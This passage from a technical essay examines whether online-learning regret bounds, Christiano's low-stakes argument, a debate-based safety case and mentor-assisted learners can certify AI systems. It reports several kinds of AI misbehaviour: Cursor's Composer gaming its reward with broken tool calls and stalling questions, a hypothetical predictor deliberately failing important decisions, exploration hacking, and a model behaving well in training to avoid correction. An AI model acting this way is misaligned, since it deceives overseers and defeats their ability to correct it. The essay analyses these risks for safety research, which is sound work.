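The method requires one fixed expected loss L, so the data must come from one distribution. On an arbitrary sequence, the online learner still has a regret bound, but the bound covers the proposals w_t, which the method never uses to make predictions. The developer therefore gives up a guarantee that holds on any sequence to get a good last predictor.

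Later conversions make x_T approach the optimum faster. *Optimistic Online-to-Batch Conversions for Accelerated Convergence and Universality* (Yan, Zhao and Zhou, 2025) uses simple gradient descent and obtains an excess loss that shrinks as 1/T² when the loss is convex and smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually. The output is again a weighted average of the proposals. The 1/T² rate assumes exact gradients. When the gradients come from randomly drawn examples, Cutkosky's bounds contain a further sampling term of order 1/√T. Faster optimisation does not remove that term, so it does little to tighten a certificate.

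Ordinary SGD does no averaging and returns the weights from its last update. Two recent papers extend the guarantees for these weights. *Last-Iterate Complexity of SGD for Convex and Smooth Stochastic Problems* (2025) proves a guarantee for convex, smooth losses without an assumption about the variance of the gradients, and reports that such an assumption had been believed necessary. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Unbounded Problems* (2026) covers convex losses that need not be smooth and whose slopes may be unbounded.

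The last predictor can still be worse than the average one. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) bounds its excess loss by the average excess loss over the run plus a weighted sum of squared gradient lengths. The gradient from k rounds before the end has a weight proportional to 1/k, so large gradients late in training raise the bound the most. For convex losses with kinks, *Nearly Tight Almost Sure Convergence Rates for the Last iterate of SGD* (2026) cites a bound of order (ln T)/√T, where ln T is about 14 after a million rounds. The same paper notes that if the learning rate stays constant, the bound required for high confidence can grow as a power of 1/δ, whereas the bounds above grow only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

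All of these theorems assume a convex loss, but neural network losses are not convex. The best evidence that the theory might still describe neural networks comes from Schedule-Free training, a family of methods that also keeps a running average. At one extreme setting, which developers seldom use, these methods compute gradients at the average, as Cutkosky's method does. *ScheduleFree+* reports that the loss of large language models trained at this setting falls in proportion to 1/√T after an initial phase, as the convex bound would suggest, and that early losses accurately predict later ones.

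This helps a developer plan a long training run. It supports a certificate less strongly, because a good fit on past runs does not prove a limit on the next one. Proofs for non-convex losses are still at an early stage. *Understanding Schedule-Free Methods in Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) states that comprehensive analysis for such losses was largely missing before its own results. Convergence theorems for these losses usually show that training reaches weights where the gradient is close to zero, but the loss there may still be high.

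### After the updates stop

A frozen predictor keeps its guarantee only while new data come from the same distribution. For example, the threshold learned from 459 independent examples errs only on inputs in the small gap between it and the true θ. If every input after release falls in that gap, the frozen threshold errs every time, even though the correct labelling rule has not changed. A learner that kept updating would move its threshold after the first mistake and then err only on inputs still closer to θ.

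A mistake bound rules out further errors by a frozen learner only if the learner made the maximum number of mistakes before it was frozen. For example, the Perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes when the margin is 0.1. If it has made 99 in training and keeps updating after release, it can make only one more, whatever the inputs. If the operator freezes it after 99, it can repeat the remaining mistake indefinitely, because nothing corrects the weights. Developers can rarely bring a learner to the maximum before release, since real data may never force that many mistakes, and finding the remaining errors deliberately would mean searching the whole space of inputs.

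A guarantee for a frozen predictor therefore needs an assumption that connects past data with future data. Perdomo and Recht make this point about predicting the next bit from the average of earlier bits. Theorems can describe how well the average did on the bits seen so far, but treating it as informative about the next bit requires a separate assumption that the process stays stable.

The assumption can be weaker than a fixed distribution. *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* (2024) applies the conversion to examples that depend on one another. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, keep independent draws but let the distribution change from round to round. They measure the change between two distributions by their discrepancy, which is the largest difference in expected loss for any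 predictor in the class. A change that does not affect any predictor's expected loss has zero discrepancy. For example, if none of the candidate spam filters uses the time of day, a shift toward more email at night does not matter.

Their conversion applies to an average of the learner's predictions in which some rounds may count more than others. With a convex loss between 0 and 1, and equal weight on the last m rounds, the expected loss on the next example is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

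average loss in those m rounds + average discrepancy between those rounds and the next + √(2 ln(1/δ) / m).

Suppose the discrepancy between consecutive transactions is at most one in a million. The second term, which accounts for drift, is then at most about m/2,000,000. A larger m reduces the third term, which accounts for the limited sample, but increases the drift term by including older data. At 99% confidence, the best choice is about 21,000 transactions. Drift adds 1.0 percentage points and the limited sample adds 2.1, so the certified loss is 3.1 points above the measured loss. Using a million past transactions would make the sample term much smaller but raise the drift term to 50 points.

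Unlike the bound for independent data, this one has a floor that more data cannot lower. For a class with VC dimension d and drift Δ per round, the excess loss a learner can guarantee is of order (dΔ)^(1/3), and Mohri and Muñoz Medina note that earlier work proved this rate the best possible in general. The bound also grows after the predictor is frozen. In the example, each further transaction can add another millionth, so after 100,000 transactions the certified loss has risen by another 10 points. An operator who can tolerate an extra 5 points would have to replace the frozen predictor after about 19,000 transactions.

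The operator also has to know the drift rate. Measuring a discrepancy normally requires labels from both distributions, and labels from the future are unavailable. Mohri and Muñoz Medina show that unlabelled samples are enough if some predictor in the class is always right. They suggest collecting these samples daily for tasks such as spam filtering, where the distribution may stay the same within a day. An operator can use the samples to detect changes in the inputs up to today, but still has to assume a limit on tomorrow's change. In their experiments, which used artificial data, they gave the algorithm the true discrepancies.

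### Frozen releases and live training

Most developers of large models deploy frozen copies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order in January 2026 as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. The deployed model does not learn from its conversations with users. Developers may collect feedback, but they use it to train a new version, which they evaluate before release. Evaluators therefore test the same model that people later use.

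None of the conversions above certifies such a model. Its loss is not convex in the weights, its developers train it in several stages with different objectives, and they release something close to the last predictor. They have to rely on tests of the frozen model and on the assumption that use will resemble the tests.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its models much more often. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* describes a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company trains it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase a numerical reward. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0, so making a suggestion increases the expected reward only when the user is more than 25% likely to accept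 it. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Releasing a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and collecting data on it takes 1.5 to 2 hours, so the model handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests before the next update. This delay also appears in Christiano's bound for low-stakes settings.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards and updates all the weights. Cursor then runs the new checkpoint on evaluations, including its own CursorBench, and releases it only if the scores show no significant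 decline.

The company also ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different users over the same period. Edits by the improved Composer 1.5 remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. Each group reacts to the version it receives, so the comparison, unlike ordinary regret, includes the short-term reactions that policy regret was designed to capture. It does not show how users would behave after months with either version, and average gains of 2% or 3% are weak evidence about rare errors.

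Live training also gave Composer opportunities for reward hacking, which means earning reward in ways the developers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases:

- **Broken tool calls.** Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls. The training process originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to issue a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail, which spared it a negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.
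- **Clarifying questions.** Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made. It learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it received no penalty for code it did not write. The developers noticed the falling rate of edits in their monitoring and changed the reward.

A regret bound would not have prevented either case, because it limits only the loss that the system records. Suppose a model can complete 70 of 100 tasks. If it issues a broken tool call on each of the other 30 and the system discards those attempts, its recorded success rate is 100%, and no competitor can have a better record. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes such behaviour easier to catch, because real users notice when a model fails to help them. That is plausible for a broken tool call, but less so for behaviour that users like and that harms them later, such as flattery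 or insecure code that runs without errors.

Cursor's practice combines two rows of the table at the start of the section. Over a month, users meet a changing sequence of predictors, but each checkpoint stays fixed for a few hours, so the company can test it as a frozen copy. At one checkpoint every five hours, that is about 1,750 tests a year. If each test were wrong 1% of the time, about 18 would be wrong in a year. An operator with fresh test examples for every checkpoint could have 99% confidence in all the tests at once by making the margins of error about 1.6 times as wide, which is manageable.

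Small declines are harder to control. Suppose a test compares each checkpoint only with the one before it and misses any decline below 0.1 percentage points. After a week, or about 34 checkpoints, the model could be almost 3.4 points worse without failing a test. Comparing every checkpoint with one fixed reference version avoids this problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes such a rule, which it calls a drift bound. A deployed model would have to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and a larger change would trigger a new evaluation.

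The Initiative is mainly concerned with models that learn continuously from users. Evaluators of such a model would have "evaluated a product, but users consume a process". Its essay gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses to help with hacking. Some users object that they are security professionals, and many are telling the truth. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it may gradually refuse less often, without anyone attacking it, until the original evaluation no longer describes it. A regret bound applies to a process, but in this example a bound on user dissatisfaction could hold even as the refusals disappeared.

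Regulation mostly assumes a frozen model as well. According to the Initiative, the EU AI Act, the British approach and US executive orders all separate development from deployment and place most checks before deployment. The Initiative suggests that regulators could require developers to log what a model learns in use, or replace one-time approval with continuous monitoring, but it describes neither idea as fully developed. It judged in January 2026 that continuous learning was still some way off for the most capable models.

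It also suggests separating a stable part of the system, which holds the safety behaviour, from a part that learns in use. An operator could then test the stable part once as a frozen object and seek a regret bound only for the learning part. The learning part could be small enough to have a convex loss, as in a simple wrapper around a frozen network.

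## Average performance and rare serious errors

A regret bound limits a system's total extra error compared with the best predictor in a comparison class, so it can hold even when the system makes many serious errors. Suppose a theorem guarantees that the system's error rate is at most 0.1 percentage points higher than that predictor's. Over 100 million decisions, that allows 100,000 extra errors. The theorem does not limit when they happen or which decisions they affect, so they could be misspelled words spread over a year or wrong drug doses in one week.

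A system can also enter deployment with much of this allowance unused. In an online discussion, *“Max out the regret during training” is extremely infeasible*, one participant notes that a model whose regret so far is 1,000 below the proven limit could get the next 1,000 answers wrong without exceeding it. Another replies that an operator who needs one good result could run the task 1,001 times. That works for a task people can safely repeat, but not for a decision that arises only once. The first participant adds that the remaining errors might come after deployment, when people may give feedback too slowly to correct a fast system.

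### Christiano's low-stakes argument

Christiano responds by identifying situations where a bound on the total is enough. In *Low-stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so only average behaviour over long periods matters. Those periods must be much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain. AI systems must also be unable to corrupt their training or seize resources quickly, because retraining could not reverse that.

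The formal version compares the system with an aligned model, one that acts as its operators intend. As before, the latency k is the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change expected utility if an aligned model makes every later decision. The goal is a total utility within about ρk√T of what an aligned model would have achieved by making all T decisions. Christiano argues for this bound in detail for k = 1. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y in round t and an aligned model takes over afterwards. Let y_t be the system's actual output and a_t the output an aligned model would have chosen.

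1. Start with a history in which an aligned model makes every decision.
2. Replace its decision in the first round with the system's. This lowers utility by U_1(a_1) − U_1(y_1), which is at most ρ.
3. Do the same in the second round, then the third, and so on. No utility goes missing between steps, because U_t(y_t) already assumes that an aligned model makes the next decision, so it equals U_{t+1}(a_{t+1}).
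4. After T replacements, the history is the one that actually happened. The total shortfall is therefore the sum of U_t(a_t) − U_t(y_t) over all rounds.
5. If the loss is convex and the aligned model is fixed, SGD keeps this sum to order ρk√T.

Only the last step needs convexity. The others hold for any system, including a neural network. For neural networks, Christiano relies instead on his conjecture that SGD competes with the best learnable model. The aligned model in the comparison may also change as the system learns. Christiano expects similar methods to cover this case, but would accept a comparison with the most capable aligned model at the end of training.

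The shortfall in step 4 is a kind of policy regret, because it compares what happened with what would have happened if an aligned model had been used from the start. No learner can keep policy regret low against every adaptive adversary, but the proofs of this rely on single actions with lasting effects, which a small ρ rules out. Against tit-for-tat, for example, one defection gains 2 points and then loses 3 in the next round, for a net loss of 1. Against an opponent who never forgives, one defection loses at least 2 points in every remaining round, so ρ grows with the length of the game and the situation is not low-stakes.

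This bookkeeping makes the objective harder to define, because scoring a decision by U_t requires judging its long-term consequences. Christiano accepts that nobody can do this exactly, since the best decision may depend on facts that produce no feedback for years. He therefore settles for a system that does as well as an aligned model in subjective expectation, instead of on every possible sequence. This is a considerable concession, because the main attraction of online guarantees was that they hold on every sequence. Christiano regards finding a good objective as the main remaining difficulty.

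A deployment can also be unsafe as a whole even when each decision is low-stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. Each step is low-stakes, but an AI system could still do great damage by taking steps that people do not understand.

### How much the retraining delay costs

If ρ = 1, k = 1,000 and T = 100 million, the target ρk√T is 1,000 × 10,000 = 10 million, or 0.1 per decision. The loss on any decision is at most 1, so the target allows an average loss of a tenth of the worst case, which few operators would accept.

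A simple argument suggests a much smaller figure. Divide the decisions into blocks of 1,000, keep the model fixed within each block, and treat the block as a single round. There are T/k = 100,000 such rounds, and the loss in each is at most ρk = 1,000. A square-root bound then gives

ρk × √(T/k) = ρ√(kT),

which is about 316,000, or 0.003 per decision. Feedback on a block may arrive too late for the next one, but waiting one more block raises the bound only by a factor of about 1.4.

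Research on delayed feedback supports this figure. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013) describes a method by Weinberger and Ordentlich that runs k copies of a learner in rotation. With a latency of 1,000, the first copy makes decisions 1, 1,001, 2,001 and so on, and the second starts at decision 2. Each copy receives its feedback before its next turn, so it faces an ordinary online learning problem with T/k rounds. If each copy's regret is about √(T/k), the total is about k√(T/k), or √(kT).

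No method can do much better in the worst case, because an adversary can hold the losses fixed for k rounds at a time. Feedback on each block then arrives only after the losses have changed. The same rule for combining copies appears in *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) for general convex losses. *Slowly Changing Adversarial Bandit Algorithms are Efficient for Discounted MDPs* (2022) applies it to bandit feedback, where a constant delay of H rounds increases regret from order √T to order √(HT).

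Delays vary in practice. A bank learns about some frauds within hours and about others only when a customer reads an old statement. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) gives a delay term that grows with the square root of the total delay across all decisions. If every decision waits k rounds, the total is kT and the term is √(kT), as before. Suppose one decision in a thousand waits 10 million rounds instead of 1,000. The total delay rises elevenfold, but the term rises only from about 0.003 to 0.01 per decision.

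The choice of formula can determine whether a bound is vacuous. Cursor's edit-prediction model handles at least 25 million requests (k) between updates and about 146 billion (T) a year. Over a year, ρk√T comes to 65ρ per request, which is vacuous because the loss on any request is at most ρ, while ρ√(kT) comes to 0.013ρ. Both formulas leave out a factor that depends on the size of the comparison class and is about 1.9 for exponential weights over 1,000 predictors. They also require a learner with a proven regret bound, which Cursor's network does not have.

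Neither formula helps when one decision can do great harm. If the worst decision does a million times the harm of an ordinary error, the figure of 0.003 becomes about 3,000 ordinary errors per decision. Reducing that to 0.01 ordinary errors per decision with the same latency would take 10^19 decisions, or 68 million years at 400 million decisions a day.

### A safety case based on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute use the low-stakes argument as part of a safety case, which sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The case is for an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. They call it a sketch because some of the evidence does not exist yet. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as falsified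 results.

The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and might do one to two weeks of human work in that time. It then sends back a research paper, and the operators reset the datacentre. People may be unable to judge the work of such a capable system, so developers train it through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a model that simulates human judges decides the small points the argument depends on, and developers reward the systems accordingly. They hope that honest answers will earn the most reward.

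The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate does not drift past a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. The system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with an error rate of ε.

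Online training supports the claim about drift. After release, the operators continue to check every answer and action through debate, and retrain the agent every k steps with the same reward. If the error rate rises because the agent meets unfamiliar problems, further training should lower the error rate again. This requires the operators to update the agent often enough and to apply the updates to every copy.

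Buhl and colleagues also express the result as a regret bound of order ρk√T + ρε′T. The first term comes from Christiano. The second covers errors that remain even when the debate game works as intended, and it grows in proportion to the number of decisions, T. With ε′ = 0.1% and 100 million decisions, the second term allows 100,000 errors of the worst kind. More retraining cannot remove these errors, just as it could not stop Composer's broken tool calls while the training process discarded those calls.

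The sketch therefore treats these errors as the coordinated actions of a highly capable saboteur. It argues that sabotage would take at least some number Z of bad actions, and that the agent cannot take that many before the reset. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, and sabotage takes 10 bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of 10 or more in one run is about one in 9 million. But an average error rate does not imply independence. An agent that made no errors in nine runs and ten in the next would have the same average, and would succeed in a tenth of its runs. The safety case therefore needs evidence about how errors cluster as well as how many there are.

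Operators would also check each finished paper more thoroughly. They would train a version of the model as a checker, hold several debates about the paper, and use the paper only if it passed every debate. Sabotage should then require more bad actions.

The largest gap concerns exploration. Reinforcement learning can reward only the strategies a model tries. In exploration hacking, a model avoids strategies that would earn high rewards so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument that would expose its own dishonest answers. Training could then converge without reaching the equilibrium the safety case requires. Buhl and colleagues assume an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model is not forgoing substantial reward. They suggest several ways to look for one, such as training a second model to predict what further exploration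 would earn, but say that nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust guarantee.

When stakes are high, two of the four claims fail. One is that an error rate of ε is tolerable, which is false by definition because a few errors are enough to cause disaster. The other is that the error rate will not drift, which fails because online training corrects a model only after it has acted. A model that behaved well in training to avoid correction could do irreversible harm in its first hours of use. Operators would need evidence about the model's behaviour in new situations before those situations arose, and online guarantees were supposed to make that evidence unnecessary.

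One of Buhl and colleagues' ideas for such cases is to apply debate to several candidate actions before the system takes any of them, so that training can correct some errors before they have effects. They consider this a partial remedy, and judge that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques, even for low stakes.

### Earning credit on trivial details

An average can hide errors even when no single decision is catastrophic. Christiano's *Online guarantees and AI control* describes a hypothetical predictor that performs as well overall as any strategy a human could carry out, and is far better than humans at predicting a trivial detail that looks random to them. Each time it predicts the detail correctly, it adds a point to a running total. Whenever someone uses it for an important decision, it subtracts a point and gives a completely wrong answer.

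Suppose the predictor answers a million questions. Of these, 100,000 concern the trivial detail and 10,000 are important. On the rest, it does as well as the best human strategy.

| Type of question | Number | Errors by the best human strategy | Errors by the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial detail | 100,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Important | 10,000 | 200 | 10,000 |

The predictor gets every important question wrong but makes 30,200 fewer total errors than the best human strategy, so it easily satisfies a guarantee of low regret against humans.

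Christiano calls this behaviour very unnatural and does not expect it from real predictors, but the argument shows that the guarantee alone cannot rule it out. A milder version can occur without any intent, because a model that improves quickly on easy, frequent questions can get worse on important ones while its average improves.

One reply is to weight losses by importance. If an error on an important question counts 100 times as much as any other, the 40,000 points earned on trivial details pay for only 400 extra important errors. The learner's regret bound allows some more. When the largest possible loss in round t is w_t, the proof for exponential weights gives a bound of

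√(ln N × (sum of all w_t²) / 2).

For 1,000 predictors, this is about 18,700 in the example, which allows another 187 errors on important questions. In total, the predictor could make 587 more errors on the important questions than the best human strategy, or 5.9% of those questions, instead of getting all of them wrong.

Running a separate learner on the important questions completely prevents good performance on other questions from offsetting errors on these. That learner's regret bound over 10,000 rounds is 186 errors, or 1.9%. The operator has to identify each important question before the learner answers it, whereas weighting requires that information only when the loss arrives.

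Both methods fail when the important decisions are very rare. With 1,000 predictors, the separate bound allows 5.9 extra errors on ten decisions, and on three decisions it guarantees nothing. Both methods also depend on someone recognising which decisions are important. A request to summarise an email looks routine even if the email contains instructions for a bank transfer, and a predictor could make its extra errors on exactly the decisions to which people gave too little weight.

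Christiano suggests changing the comparison class to include simple modifications of the predictor itself. The class might include every strategy a human could carry out while consulting the predictor, or every linear predictor that takes the predictor's output as an extra input. A predictor that does well against such a class cannot easily be improved.

In the example, one modification uses human judgment on important questions and the predictor on everything else. It makes 9,800 fewer errors than the predictor. With 1,000 modifications in the class, a regret bound of 1,860 errors over a million rounds would therefore rule out the predictor's behaviour. But if only 1,000 questions were important and humans erred on 20 of them, the predictor could get all 1,000 wrong with a regret of 980, which is within the bound. Comparing with modifications therefore works best together with weighting.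 It also still depends on recognising importance, because it needs a modification that can tell important questions from trivial ones.

Defining the class through the predictor is also a problem because any change to the predictor changes the class. An operator can freeze the predictor and let an online learner choose among modifications of it, but the guarantee then compares the combined system only with modifications of the frozen predictor, not with modifications of the combined system. Christiano calls the approach "unsatisfying".

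### Asking for help before acting

Retraining and reweighting let the system learn from harm it has already done. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can ask for help before it acts. In each round, the learner receives an input and either acts on its own or asks a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises a diagnostic system. The mentor shows what they would do, and the learner does it.

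Each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. Plaut and colleagues multiply these payoffs instead of adding them, because the product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. A system with a 0.1% risk per round has an average payoff of 99.9%, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 rounds is about 0.005%.

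Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T rounds minus the learner's chance. In ordinary online learning, total regret may grow as long as the average per round shrinks. Here, total regret must approach zero as T grows, and so must the fraction of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor for help. The learner never sees the payoffs, because people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

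Plaut and colleagues assume that experience carries over between similar inputs, a condition they call local generalization. Under this condition, replacing the mentor's action for input x with the mentor's action for input x′ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe on x by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. The larger the constant L, the faster advice can become unreliable with distance.

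Even with this assumption, the goal is impossible in general. The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many equal sections, each with its own safe action. The wrong action is harmless at the edge of a section and most dangerous in the middle. Advice about one section gives no information about the others. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a learner that asks 1,000 questions must guess in at least 9,000 sections. It takes the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds, with an average catastrophe risk of one in 40,000 each time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001%, compared with 100% for the mentor.

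As the number of rounds T grows, the proof increases the number of sections, keeping it well above the number of questions but well below T. Any learner that asks in a vanishing fraction of rounds then has worst-case regret approaching 1, the largest possible value. This holds even if the inputs are independent and the learner knows all of them and L in advance, because the mentor's possible policies become too varied to learn.

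The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. Either the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or it has a finite VC dimension and a smoothed adversary chooses the inputs. The learner must know the class, and the mentor's policy must be in it. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It replaces the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it.
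2. In a small random share of rounds, it asks the mentor and uses exponential weights to favour the policies that gave the mentor's answer.
3. In the other rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights and considers the action that policy recommends.
4. If no stored example in which the mentor took the same action lies close enough to the current input, the learner asks the mentor and stores the answer.
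5. Otherwise it takes the recommended action.

Exponential weights limits the number of mistakes, and asking the mentor about unfamiliar inputs limits the risk from each one. For one-dimensional inputs and 100 million rounds, the algorithm asks whenever the nearest relevant example is more than about 0.000005 away. Leaving out constants, logarithms, L and the size of the class, it makes about 460 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 0.000005, for a total of about 0.2%. The mentor answers questions in about 4.6 million rounds, or 4.6% of the total. The total risk is lower for longer deployments because the algorithm chooses a smaller distance when it knows there will be more rounds.

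### Actions that cannot be undone

The 2024 result covers only avoiding catastrophe. A system that must also achieve a goal has to take actions that change its later situations, sometimes permanently. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner without help or prior knowledge cannot tell which is which, and it has only one attempt.

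Many earlier guarantees avoided the problem by comparing the learner with a good policy in the situations the learner reached. Under that comparison, a learner whose action has left it with low reward forever has no further regret, because no policy could do better from there. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Like policy regret, this comparison includes the consequences of each action.

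The first step of the proof takes an ordinary online learner that needs feedback in every round and lets it ask the mentor only in randomly chosen rounds. If it asks in one round in 100, its mistake bound becomes 100 times the bound for the rounds in which it asked. The second step makes the learner also ask in unfamiliar situations, which limits the harm from each mistake. The last step shows that any learner with a small enough total risk of catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. If the learner's total added risk over T rounds is at most r in every environment that satisfies the assumptions, its reward is at most (T + 1) × r below the mentor's. Roughly, the learner's path departs from the mentor's with probability at most r, and after a departure the learner loses at most one unit of reward per round.

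The average reward lost per round and the share of rounds with a question both approach zero as T grows, but the rate depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table gives the values for 100 million rounds, calculated using only the powers of T in the theorems.

| Dimensions | Added risk of catastrophe (2024 result) | Rounds with a question (2024 result) | Reward lost per round, and rounds with a question (2025 result) |
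|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 4.6% | 1% |
| 3 | 7% | 27% | 10% |
| 10 | 42% | 65% | 43% |
| 100 | 91% | 96% | 91% |

With ten dimensions, the learner asks for help about half the time after 100 million rounds, and the guarantee is still weak. This is because the number of examples needed to have one close to every possible situation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when there are many dimensions, and suggest that starting with a set of the mentor's decisions could improve them considerably.

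The dimensions can be those of any description of the situation in which nearby cases carry similar risks, so their number need not match the number of pixels in an image or words in a document. In a medical scan, for example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks of cancer. The learner does not need to be given this description, but it must be able to measure exactly how far a new case is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because building the finite list of policies takes too much computation.

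The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. If a mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, a learner that matches it has no regret and the same 5% chance. Plaut and colleagues suggested in 2024 that if no mentor for an application is almost always safe, it may be better not to build the application. A doctor may be safe enough to mentor a diagnostic system, but the safety case based on debate concerns research that people may be unable to judge without help.

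## Guarantees for a correction layer around a fixed network

Online guarantees weaken quickly as the learner adjusts more parameters. An operator can therefore freeze the network and let an online learner adjust a single number, such as a threshold on the network's output or an offset added to that output. The network can be any size, because the guarantee does not depend on its weights.

Suppose a network reads a medical scan and gives each possible diagnosis a score that measures how poorly it fits the scan. The system then lists every diagnosis whose score is at or below a threshold. A miss is a case where the true diagnosis is not on the list, and coverage is the fraction of cases without a miss.

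Conformal prediction is the standard way to set the threshold from past cases. With 999 past cases and a coverage target of 90%, the system sets its threshold at the 900th smallest score among the true diagnoses in those cases. If every ordering of the past cases and the new one is equally likely, the new case's true score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it falls within the threshold with probability 90%. This condition holds for independent draws from one distribution but fails when the data shift.

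### Adaptive conformal inference

In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès keep the network and adjust how cautious the threshold is after every round:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and err(t) is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. In round t, the system uses past scores to set a threshold aimed at a miss rate of α(t), called the level. A lower level gives a longer list. The system lists every diagnosis when the level is below 0 and none when it is above 1. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a covered case raises it by 0.0005, so the level stays steady when one case in ten is a miss.

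The proof that the miss rate approaches α is short:

1. The level always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Below 0 the system lists everything and cannot miss, so the level rises. Above 1 it lists nothing and must miss, so the level falls. No single step is larger than γ.
2. Adding up all the updates gives α(T+1) = α(1) + γ × (αT − number of misses).
3. Rearranging gives miss rate − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT).
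4. By step 1, the numerator is at most max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ in size.

On every data sequence, therefore,

|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (γT).

If the level starts at 0.1, the bound is 181/T. That is 0.18 after 1,000 rounds, which is very loose for a target of 0.1, and 0.0018 after 100,000. Most of the bound allows for missing too rarely. For missing too often, the numerator in step 3 is at most 0.105, so the system can never exceed its target number of misses by more than 21. After 1,000 rounds, its miss rate is at most 12.1%.

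Unlike a regret bound, this is an absolute limit that an operator can state in advance, even if the network is poor. A poor network leads to longer lists, and the theorem does not limit their length. The certificate covers the long-run miss rate of the network and its updating threshold together, but not whether the list misses for any particular patient. It holds only if the system can always fall back on a list that cannot miss. A chatbot has no such list, so its operator would need a substitute, such as passing the question to a person.

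Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of how much stock prices would vary, with a target of 90% coverage. They show four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because a fixed level clearly failed on them. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, coverage with the fixed level fell during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage over 500-day windows varied no more than it would have if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss.

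### Coverage without information

The main criticism is that coverage is too easy to achieve. A system without a network can reach 90% coverage on any data by listing every diagnosis for nine of every ten patients and none for the tenth.

Adaptive conformal inference can turn into this system. Its bound shrinks as the step size γ grows, so an operator who looked only at the bound would choose a very large γ. With γ = 10, the bound is 1.09/T instead of 181/T, but each covered case raises the level by 1 and each miss lowers it by 9. If the level starts at 0.1, the system uses the network's scores once in every ten rounds. It lists everything in the other nine, except that if the network's own list was right, one of those nine rounds has an empty list.

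Hallberg Szabadváry (2024), in *Nothing Conformal about Adaptive Conformal Inference*, points out that the proof uses only the system's behavior at the two extremes, where it lists every diagnosis or none. The bound would still hold if the system output random lists at the confidence levels in between. Hallberg Szabadváry argues that operators should at least require nested lists, meaning that raising the confidence level never removes a diagnosis. Otherwise, a shorter list could come with a higher confidence level.

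The same paper shows that the correction can still be useful. In one experiment, models trained to predict the quality of white wines were then tested on red ones, with a target miss rate of 10%. A conformal method missed 21% of the time with a fixed level and 10.3% with the adaptive one. A simpler method without conformal calibration missed 9.3% with the adaptive level and had a better combined score for interval width and misses. The conformal method also gave an infinitely wide interval at least once in 696 of 1,000 runs, while the simpler method did so in eight. Both methods satisfied the coverage guarantee, so an operator could not have used it to choose between them.

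### The case for defensive forecasting

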